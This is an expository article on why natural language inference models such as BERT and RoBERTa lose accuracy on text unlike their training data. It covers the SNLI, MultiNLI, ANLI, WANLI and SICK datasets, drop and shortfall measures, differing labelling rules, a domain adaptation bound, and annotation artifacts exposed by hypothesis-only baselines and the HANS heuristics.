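# Why natural language inference models lose accuracy on text unlike their training data

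## What natural language inference models are trained on, and how a loss on new text is measured

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of judging one text, the hypothesis, against another that is taken as true, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if it conflicts with it, and neutral if it does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may be fully grown and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at the same time. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples in their instructions to the people who wrote the dataset for *A large annotated corpus for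 learning natural language inference*. The labels depend on what an ordinary reader with ordinary knowledge of the world would conclude, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

Most NLI models of the past several years start from a pre-trained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on pairs of texts with known labels. The finished model takes in a premise and a hypothesis together and produces a score $s$ for each label. A standard function, the softmax, turns the three scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

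$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{e^{s_{\text{ent}}} + e^{s_{\text{neu}}} + e^{s_{\text{con}}}}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest $p_y$. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against reading these scores as probabilities, especially on text unlike the training data. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

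NLI began as a test of language understanding, but the models are now used to check text. To check a summary, a developer can supply the source article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and treat anything other than entailment as a possible error. The same method can check a claim against its evidence, or a chatbot's answer against the passage it should be based on. Schuster and colleagues also used a model to look for disagreements between different language versions of a Wikipedia article's introduction, after machine translation into English. Among 53 sentences about the novel *Dracula*, the model ranked the French article's statement of Bram Stoker's nationality as the most suspect. That statement conflicted with the other versions and had been in the article for more than five years.

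In uses like these, the text rarely resembles what the model learned from. Even switching to another benchmark can lower accuracy. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) found an average drop of 24.9 percentage points. The way people made the training sets helps explain such losses.

### The main datasets

Bowman and colleagues' dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), takes almost all its premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 photo captions. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Every premise received one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are equally common by design.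 About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label without knowing which label the author had intended. The "gold" label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. About 98% of these pairs had such a majority, but only 58% were unanimous, and an individual's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. That figure is a rough estimate of human performance, and models have exceeded it. The best test accuracy listed on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* is 93.1%, from 2021.

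Captions describe visible scenes in short, literal sentences and rarely cover beliefs, past events or what ought to happen. To widen the range, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, applied the same method to different sources. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of American English. Only five genres appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five, which include fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test data. Researchers can therefore test a model on "matched" pairs, from the genres it trained on, or "mismatched" pairs, from the other genres. The labels are again balanced, because each worker wrote one hypothesis per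 label. Both corpora are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses them as benchmarks for large language models.

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked writers to fool a model. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's scores after every attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. When the model erred, two other people checked that the writer's label was correct, and a third broke any tie. There were three rounds, and each later round used a stronger model that had also trained on the data from earlier rounds. Writers found the later models harder to fool, and verified errors fell from 18% of examples in the first round to between 8% and 9% in the other two.

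The resulting dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training pairs. It is harder than SNLI and MultiNLI, and it also differs from them in its premises, which are passages of several sentences, mostly from Wikipedia. Nie and colleagues estimate that 58% of the development examples they inspected require outside knowledge or additional facts. The training set also includes the examples that the model got right, whose labels nobody verified, while the development and test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and people verified.

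A language model wrote most of the text in WANLI. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) first trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. They grouped each of these with four similar examples that had the same label, then prompted GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to write new pairs on the same pattern. An automatic filter kept the half on which RoBERTa's predictions were least stable. Two crowdworkers then labelled each remaining pair and could revise its wording. Only 3.54% of the final 107,885 examples were revised, so people contributed almost entirely by labelling pairs and discarding bad ones.

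WANLI's training set has 38,511 entailments, 48,977 neutral pairs and only 15,397 contradictions, because GPT-3 had trouble imitating examples of contradiction. The set is about a quarter the size of MultiNLI, yet RoBERTa trained on it did better than RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets that Liu and colleagues tried, so the amount of training data is a poor guide to performance on other datasets.

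SICK, which Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) presented in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, is older and much smaller, with just under 10,000 pairs. Its sentences come from descriptions of images and videos, so its subject matter is close to SNLI's. A partly automatic procedure built the pairs around features such as negation and relative clauses, instead of having workers invent hypotheses. One pair matches a sentence about a man pushing a bicycle with the same sentence changed to begin "There is no man". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis considered SICK too small for training and used it only as a test set, and it is used the same way here.

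### How long the inputs are

The training sets all consist of short texts. Schuster and colleagues measured the inputs in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model divides text into. They trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and VitaminC draws on Wikipedia edits that change whether a claim holds. They tested on DocNLI, a collection of long texts mostly from the news, on SummaC, which compares summaries with their sources, and on ContractNLI, which compares short statements with whole contracts.

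| Dataset | Use | Hypothesis: mean tokens (10th–90th percentile) | Premise: mean tokens (10th–90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Training | 9.5 (5–15) | 16.9 (9–27) |
| MultiNLI | Training | 13.2 (7–20) | 27.6 (9–50) |
| ANLI | Training | 13.3 (7–21) | 80.0 (53–111) |
| FEVER | Training | 12.5 (8–18) | 48.0 (21–82) |
| VitaminC | Training | 18.2 (10–29) | 43.0 (19–72) |
| DocNLI, without its ANLI pairs | Testing | 98.9 (52–144) | 530.2 (70–1,312) |
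| SummaC | Testing | 62.6 (22–117) | 678.5 (240–1,234) |
| ContractNLI | Testing | 19.4 (11–27) | 2,408.8 (939–4,409) |

The average contract is 87 times as long as the average MultiNLI premise. A SummaC source at the 10th percentile of length is more than twice as long as an ANLI premise at the 90th. Many models of this period accept at most 512 tokens, so they cannot process most contracts whole.

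The datasets also differ in hypothesis length. ContractNLI's hypotheses are about as long as those in the training data, but DocNLI's are ten times as long as SNLI's. A hypothesis of 99 tokens will often make several claims, and the premise may support some while leaving others open. A poor result on DocNLI could come from the long premise, the many claims or the news content, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

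### Three kinds of mismatch

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is a pair of premise and hypothesis and $y$ is its label. The distribution gives the probability of each pair together with each label. Test text is out-of-domain when its distribution differs from the one behind the training data. The two distributions can differ in three ways, with different consequences.

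**The inputs change.** The test set contains different kinds of text, but the correct label for any given pair stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

A model trained on photo captions and tested on contracts encounters text that differs in vocabulary and length. It would lose no accuracy if it had learned the correct label for every possible premise-hypothesis pair, but real models learn from a limited sample. They may also learn annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the way people wrote the data that let a model predict the label without any inference.

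**The label proportions change.** Some labels are more common in the test set than they were in training:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y)$$

A third of SNLI's pairs are contradictions, compared with 15% of WANLI's. This difference can change a model's accuracy even if it handles each label as well as before. Suppose a model is right on 95% of entailments, 95% of contradictions and 80% of neutral pairs. Its accuracy is 90% with balanced labels but about 88% with WANLI's proportions, because neutral pairs make up more of the test. The label proportions in the training data can also bias the model towards predicting the labels that were common there.

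**The labelling rule changes.** Annotators of the two datasets would give the same pair different labels:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats. Assuming that any two sentences describe the same event makes "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradict a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court, but without that assumption, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping universal statements. SNLI assumes a shared scene, which is much more natural for two captions of one photo than for two sentences from a newspaper. SICK seems to follow a narrower rule, closer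 to logical contradiction, judging by the small sample of errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined.

If new text is labeled under a different rule from the training data, even a model that has learned its training data perfectly will make errors. The better it has learned the old rule, the more reliably it mislabels pairs on which the rules differ, so more training pairs under the old rule will not help. Annotators can also apply the rule differently within a dataset. Two WANLI annotators read that violent crime had dropped "by almost half" and judged the hypothesis that it had not dropped by half. One chose entailment and the other contradiction.

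Real test sets usually combine these changes. Moving from SNLI to ContractNLI alters the vocabulary, the length, the mix of labels and quite possibly the standard of support. The informative experiments hold some of these fixed.

### Drop and shortfall

Let $\text{Acc}(A \to B)$ be the accuracy of a model that trained on dataset $A$ when a researcher tests it on dataset $B$. The usual way to express a loss is the drop, which compares the model's score on new text with its score at home:

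$$\text{Drop} = \text{Acc}(A \to A) - \text{Acc}(A \to B)$$

The shortfall compares it instead with a model trained for the new text:

$$\text{Shortfall} = \text{Acc}(B \to B) - \text{Acc}(A \to B)$$

Calderon and colleagues call these the Source Drop and the Target Drop. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{Drop} = \text{Shortfall} + \big[\text{Acc}(A \to A) - \text{Acc}(B \to B)\big]$$

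The term in brackets measures how much harder $B$ is than $A$ for models tested on the dataset they were trained for, so it does not involve the transferred model's score on $B$. Suppose, as Calderon and colleagues do, that a model scores 90 on its own dataset and 75 on each of two others, a drop of 15 points both times. If a model trained for the first of those two datasets would score 80 on it, the transferred model's shortfall there is 5 points. If a model trained for the second would score 70, the shortfall is −5, meaning the transferred model scores higher.

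The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about real models. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, BERT trained on MultiNLI had a drop of only 3.6 points on SNLI but a shortfall of 10.0 points. The two figures differ because SNLI is the easier dataset.

On ANLI, by contrast, most of the drop reflects the difficulty of the test set, which people filled with examples chosen because models got them wrong. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set and 31.1% on ANLI's test set, a drop of 59.7 points to slightly below chance for three balanced labels. With ANLI and FEVER added to its training data, RoBERTa still scored only 53.7% on ANLI, so the model trained without them fell short by 22.6 points.

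Calderon and colleagues tested how much of the drop in ordinary text is due to difficulty. They treated MultiNLI's five training genres as separate domains with equal amounts of training data, and fine-tuned models on each in turn. Differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the drop and 6% of the variation in the shortfall. The 83% is partly a result of arithmetic, because the difference in difficulty is one of the terms in the drop. Even so, the drops alone mainly showed which genres were hard.

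The shortfall also has weaknesses. Measuring it requires a training set for the new text, and many specialist test sets have none, so most published losses are drops. If the training set is small, the home model trained on it will be weak, and the outsider's shortfall will look too small. And if the home model gets part of its score from annotation artifacts, the shortfall will include accuracy the outsider lacks only because it hasn't learned those artifacts.

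Some test sets have only two classes, such as summaries that are faithful to their source and summaries that are not. Researchers then typically merge neutral and contradiction into "not entailed" and set a cut-off on the model's entailment score. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 90% of summaries are faithful, a program that labels every summary faithful is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, is 50%, the same as guessing. ROC AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing also gives 50%. A model can therefore have a high ROC AUC on new text and still label much of it wrongly, if the cut-off that suited its training data doesn't suit its scores on the new text.

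## Training on one benchmark and testing on another: SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

Comparing results on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK helps to separate the causes of a loss in accuracy. SNLI and MultiNLI were collected by the same method but cover different subjects, while SNLI and SICK both describe everyday scenes but differ in how their sentence pairs were built and labelled. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hoped to learn from these overlaps which factor matters most. All six models they trained on SNLI did worse on SICK than on MultiNLI, and BERT did worse by almost 19 points. If unfamiliar subjects were the main problem, the models should have done better on SICK.

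The six models were among the strongest NLI models of their time. BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a separate list of numbers, then compare the two lists. ESIM and KIM also match individual words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, and KIM adds facts about word meanings from WordNet, a hand-built database. ESIM + ELMo and BERT-base start from pre-trained language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained each model on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together, then tested it on other datasets with no further training. They tested on MultiNLI's matched development set because the test labels are not public.

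The table gives percent accuracy for BERT and for BiLSTM-max, the simplest of the six models. The SICK rows have no shortfall figure because no model in this experiment was trained on SICK.

| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM-max | Drop | Shortfall | BERT | Drop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | – | – | 90.4 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1 | – | – | 84.0 | – | – |
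| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7 | 30.4 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 9.3 | 22.3 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 31.6 | – | 56.9 | 33.5 | – |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 19.0 | – | 55.0 | 29.0 | – |
| SNLI + MultiNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 31.6 | – | 59.1 | 31.5 | – |

Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points across 30 comparisons, which covered six models on five transfers each. The average drop was 29.9 points in the 18 comparisons that used SICK as the test set and 17.2 points in the 12 between SNLI and MultiNLI. The overall average therefore depends heavily on SICK, which is a special case.

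### Which direction is worse?

Judged by the drop, BERT loses four times as much going from SNLI to MultiNLI (14.9 points) as it does going the other way (3.6). Judged by the shortfall, the transfer to SNLI is slightly worse, at 10.0 points against 8.5. SNLI's lower difficulty accounts for the reversal. BERT's home score is 6.4 points higher on SNLI than on MultiNLI. A model that moves to MultiNLI pays this gap on top of its shortfall, and a model that moves to SNLI gets it back:

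$$14.9 = 8.5 + 6.4, \qquad 3.6 = 10.0 - 6.4$$

The same reversal appears in all six models: every model trained on MultiNLI trails its SNLI-trained counterpart on SNLI by more than the SNLI-trained model trails it on MultiNLI. These shortfalls weaken one of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's conclusions, that training on several genres helps, which they based on MultiNLI models losing less accuracy on SNLI than SNLI models lose on MultiNLI. The shortfalls don't prove the opposite, since annotation artifacts in SNLI may inflate them.

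BERT's shortfalls are about half those of the other five models, which range from 15.6 to 17.6 points on MultiNLI and from 19.5 to 22.3 points on SNLI. Pre-training alone does not explain this, because ESIM + ELMo is also pre-trained and does about as badly as the rest. WordNet did not help much either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were particularly interested in KIM, which uses WordNet, because it had held up best in an earlier test that changed single words. Its average drop here was 25.5 points, slightly more than the overall average.

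### New genres under one collection method

Williams and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on MultiNLI's five unseen genres. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. A BiLSTM scored 66.9% on both, and a continuous bag-of-words model, which adds up word representations, scored 64.8% and 64.5%.

The results for single genres also show little sign of a penalty for unfamiliar text. ESIM scored 74.7% on fundraising letters, its second-best genre, without having trained on any. Its lowest score was 67.9% on *Slate* magazine, which supplied more than 77,000 of its training pairs. In this test, the difficulty of a genre mattered more than whether the model had trained on it.

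Genre does have some effect when the training data is narrow. Williams and colleagues also trained the bag-of-words model on one genre at a time, and on a sample of SNLI of about the same size. On each of the five training genres, the model trained on that genre did best. Similar genres could substitute for one another. The model trained on telephone calls did best on face-to-face conversations, and scored nearly a point higher there than on telephone calls. The model trained on SNLI did worse on every MultiNLI genre than any of the models trained on a MultiNLI genre.

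Photo captions therefore differ more from the ten genres than the genres differ from one another, at least for this simple model. This may be because a model trained on captions has seen few examples of modal verbs, verbs of belief or negation. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of MultiNLI's development pairs and in under 1% of SNLI's. Verbs of belief such as "think" appear in 19% and under 1%, and negation in 31% and 5%.

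That explanation works less well for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, since captions are simple sentences and MultiNLI covers a wide range of language. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were surprised that these models lost accuracy, and wondered whether the two datasets have different annotation artifacts. The collection methods also differed slightly. SNLI's workers wrote captions for a photo, while MultiNLI's wrote sentences about "the situation or event" in a line of text, with instructions adapted to the genre. MultiNLI's 387 writers also came from a different platform. All ten MultiNLI genres share one set of workers and closely related instructions, so comparing results on the matched and mismatched sets isolates the effect of subject matter better than comparing results on MultiNLI and SNLI.

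ESIM lost almost no accuracy on genres outside its training data, but Williams and colleagues expected mismatch between genres to become more noticeable as models learned to fit the training genres better. ESIM still got more than a quarter of the matched pairs wrong, and a model that has learned little about its training genres has little accuracy to lose on others.

### Familiar scenes, unfamiliar labels

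After training on SNLI, BERT scored 56.9% on SICK, little better than a program that answered "neutral" every time. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* that 5,605 of the dataset's 9,927 pairs are neutral, or about 56%. Pre-training, which was so useful to BERT between SNLI and MultiNLI, put it only 2.4 points ahead of BiLSTM-max on SICK. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI together, almost 943,000 pairs, added another 2.2 points.

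Only about 5 points of the 33.5-point drop come from SICK being harder than SNLI. Kalouli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SICK's own training set, which has only 4,500 pairs, and it scored 85.3% on the SICK test set. The SNLI-trained model scored about 28 points lower. The comparison is approximate because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on nearly the whole of SICK, not just its test portion.

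The different label proportions also explain little of the drop in accuracy. The hypothetical model from the WANLI example, which scores 90% with balanced labels, would score about 87% with SICK's proportions.

In an earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, on SNLI and tested it on SICK. It scored 46.7%, against 71.3% for an LSTM trained on SICK. The SNLI model labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, so it got more than half of them wrong, and neutral pairs make up more than half of the dataset. Bowman and colleagues suspected a subtle difference in how the task had been presented to the two groups of annotators. When they continued training the SNLI model on SICK's 4,500 pairs, it reached 80.8%, well above the network trained on SICK alone. Training on SNLI had therefore helped the network with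 scene descriptions, but it needed SICK examples to learn how SICK labels them.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reached a similar view from a handful of BERT's errors. In one SICK pair, the premise is "A young child is running outside over the fallen leaves" and the hypothesis describes a young child lying down on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT predicted contradiction. BERT's answer fits SNLI's rule, under which a sentence about running dogs contradicts one about sitting pets. SICK's label fits a reading in which the two sentences may describe different children. From pairs like this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis inferred that SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, where two sentences often count as contradictory if they just describe different states of affairs.

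Such a difference is likely because the annotators received different instructions. SNLI's annotators knew that both sentences were meant to describe one photo. SICK's annotators, according to Kalouli and colleagues, did not know where the sentences came from and received only a short example of each label. They had to decide for themselves whether "a child" in one sentence was the same child as in the other.

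SICK's workers did not always label similar pairs the same way, which is a problem for the idea that SICK follows a strict logical rule. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) gives the example of an ogre that snores and an ogre that does not. Strictly, these could be two different ogres, yet many of SICK's contradictions depend on treating them as the same one. *NeuralLog* (2021) contrasts two pairs with similar structure. SICK labels a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral, but a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one as a contradiction. The workers also judged each pair in both directions, and sometimes found that A contradicted B but B did not contradict A. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), large language models were inconsistent in the same way on about a tenth of the contradictory pairs of mathematical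 statements.

BERT's errors are mixed too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis printed five randomly chosen ones for the SNLI-to-SICK transfer. In two, BERT predicted contradiction where SICK has neutral, as their account predicts. In two others, it predicted neutral where SICK has contradiction. One of these pairs says that nobody is typing and that someone is typing, and the other says that a woman takes off a cloak and that a woman puts one on. A narrower rule for contradiction in SICK cannot explain why a model trained on SNLI missed these.

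### How much the labelling rule can explain

Kalouli and colleagues relabelled SICK in a way that allows a rough estimate. They assumed where possible that both sentences concern the same people and events, as SNLI does. They ran five rule-based inference programs over the corpus, accepted labels on which the programs and the original annotators sufficiently agreed, and judged the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand. They could give each of these pairs one label by strict logic and another by common sense. Of SICK's neutral pairs, 699 became contradictions by strict logic and 713 by common sense. In one of these pairs, a family is walking on a beach in the premise and sitting on it in the hypothesis.

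These changes affect about 7% of the corpus, and all changes between the three labels together affect about a tenth. *MonaLog* (2019) describes an earlier correction of part of SICK with a similar result, which changed the labels of 409 out of 3,016 pairs. Even if BERT got every changed pair wrong under the old labels and right under the new ones, its accuracy on SICK would rise by only about 10 points, less than a third of the drop.

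The real share could be larger, because Kalouli and colleagues' rule is still stricter than SNLI's. They keep a pair neutral if one person could plausibly do both things at once, such as walking and dancing. SNLI's annotators sometimes saw a conflict much more readily: all five agreed that a man driving down a lonely road contradicts a race car starting up in front of a crowd. No human rechecked 4,274 of the neutral labels in the relabelled corpus. The team accepted them because all five programs also answered "neutral", but most of these programs give that answer whenever they cannot prove entailment or contradiction. A direct test would score an SNLI-trained model on SICK pairs relabelled by SNLI's own annotators, but Kalouli and colleagues trained their models only on versions of SICK.

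Models trained on SICK also lost accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI, and most of that loss remained when they were trained on the common-sense labels instead. RoBERTa trained on the original SICK labels scored 52.2% on SNLI and 51.4% on MultiNLI's matched set. With the common-sense labels, it scored 53.0% and 57.3%. BERT scored 44.8% and 43.9% with the original labels and did slightly worse with the new ones.

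Some of the remaining loss probably comes from how closely SICK's paired sentences resemble each other. Its creators applied rules to captions, for instance to add a negation or switch to the passive, so many pairs have nearly identical wording. Such pairs are rare in SNLI, where Williams and colleagues found that only 1.6% of hypotheses differ from their premises by adding, replacing or moving one word, and another 2.5% by deletion. BERT trained on MultiNLI did not recognise that a tan dog catching a ball entails a dog "with a tan coat" catching it. HBMP made the same kind of mistake with "a guitar which is electric" and "an electric guitar". The correct labels for these pairs are clear, and dogs and guitars are familiar subjects.

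### A bound on the loss

A result from learning theory brings these causes into one inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ that has learned from a source domain $S$ and now faces a target domain $T$. The classifier belongs to a set $H$ of possible classifiers, such as all the networks that one architecture can produce. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error rates on the two domains. Then

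$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The distance $d$ depends only on the inputs, not on their labels. It measures how differently any two classifiers in $H$ can disagree on the two domains:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \Big|\Pr_{x \sim S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

The last term is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one member of $H$ that does best on both domains together:

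$$\lambda = \min_{h^* \in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)\big]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier $h^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target example, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two labels, but the same steps work for three.

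Subtracting $\varepsilon_S(h)$ from both sides shows that the drop, $\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)$, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$. For BERT trained on SNLI and tested on SICK, these two terms must add up to at least 33.5 points. A high source error does not explain the drop, since BERT gets fewer than 10% of SNLI's pairs wrong.

Most of the accuracy loss between SNLI and MultiNLI seems to come from the distance between the datasets. If their labels were incompatible, training on both should hurt. When Williams and colleagues added a sample of SNLI to ESIM's MultiNLI training data, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 60.7% to 79.7%, while its MultiNLI scores barely moved. One model can perform reasonably well on both datasets, but a model trained on only one has not learned how. ESIM lost only 0.2 points on MultiNLI's unseen genres, as expected if the distance is small and the labels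 are consistent. The bound cannot prove that the labels are consistent, because it only sets a maximum loss, and a model may lose much less.

Where SNLI and SICK would give the same pair different labels, no classifier can be right under both rules, so even the best joint classifier makes errors, which count towards $\lambda$. Another version of the bound replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two labelling rules and uses a stricter measure of distance between the inputs. Kalouli and colleagues' relabelling gives a rough estimate of that difference on SICK's sentences, about a tenth.

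For large neural networks, the ability that makes $\lambda$ small can also make the distance large. If a network can recognise from the style of a pair whether it comes from SNLI or SICK, it could apply each dataset's rule to its own pairs, and $\lambda$ would be small despite the conflict. But $H$ would then also contain two classifiers that agree on every SNLI pair and disagree on every SICK pair, which makes the distance as large as possible. Half the distance is then 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%, so the bound is more useful for listing possible causes of error than for predicting the error rate.

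Benchmarks also differ in their annotation artifacts. Suppose one classifier determines what the premise implies, while another relies on a word in the hypothesis that nearly always appears with the same label in the training corpus. The two classifiers will agree on almost every pair in that corpus, so accuracy there cannot distinguish them. Only text where the word no longer predicts the label can show the difference.

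## Cues that work only inside the training set: the HANS test

Features of the dog example in SNLI's instructions recur throughout the corpus. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment, and both match words in the sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors." The sample neutral sentence ends with a purpose clause, "to catch a stick," and such clauses are typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the example primed the workers.

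Other artifacts probably come from people writing quickly. A worker who needs a caption that is definitely true can delete words from the premise or replace them with vaguer ones. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Adding a plausible detail makes a caption neutral, so neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. For a contradiction, a worker can add "nobody" or "no," or write that the people in the photo are asleep. The word "cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. These patterns don't make any single label wrong, but the dataset as a whole is flawed because certain words appear with one label much more often than with the others.

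### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure these patterns, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis alone usually doesn't indicate whether an unseen premise supports it, so without artifacts the classifier should do little better than the majority baseline, which gives every pair the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a BiLSTM on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table gives percent accuracy.

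| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | BiLSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| SICK | 56.9 | – | 56.9 |

On SICK, whose workers labelled sentences but did not write them, the BiLSTM found no cues to exploit and predicted "neutral" every time. But artifacts can also arise when people don't write the hypotheses to order. The BiLSTM beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, including some with automatically generated hypotheses. In one of these, FN+, a program made the hypotheses by replacing words in the premise, and the false ones were often ungrammatical.

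These experiments show that the cues exist, but not that a model with access to the premise relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "Easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "Hard" pairs, which it had not. ESIM scored 85.8% on SNLI as a whole, 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 86.2% on the Easy pairs and 59.3% on the Hard ones. ESIM clearly used more than the hypotheses, since fastText, which saw only the hypotheses, scores 0% on the Hard pairs by definition. Some Hard pairs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cues, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the cues help.

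The gap is smaller for later models. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-base on SNLI. It scored 90.6% on the full test set and 80.2% on the Hard pairs, while RoBERTa-large scored 92.6% and 84.7%.

### Three shortcuts and a test built to expose them

Some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. If workers often write entailments by deleting words from the premise, a model can learn to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) identified three versions of this shortcut, which they called heuristics, and counted how many MultiNLI training examples support or contradict each one.

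| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Example where it is right | Example where it is wrong | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from the premise's words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
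| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so each row's counts include those in the rows below. The 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" becomes "I care." A model could learn a separate cue for negation to handle these pairs and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

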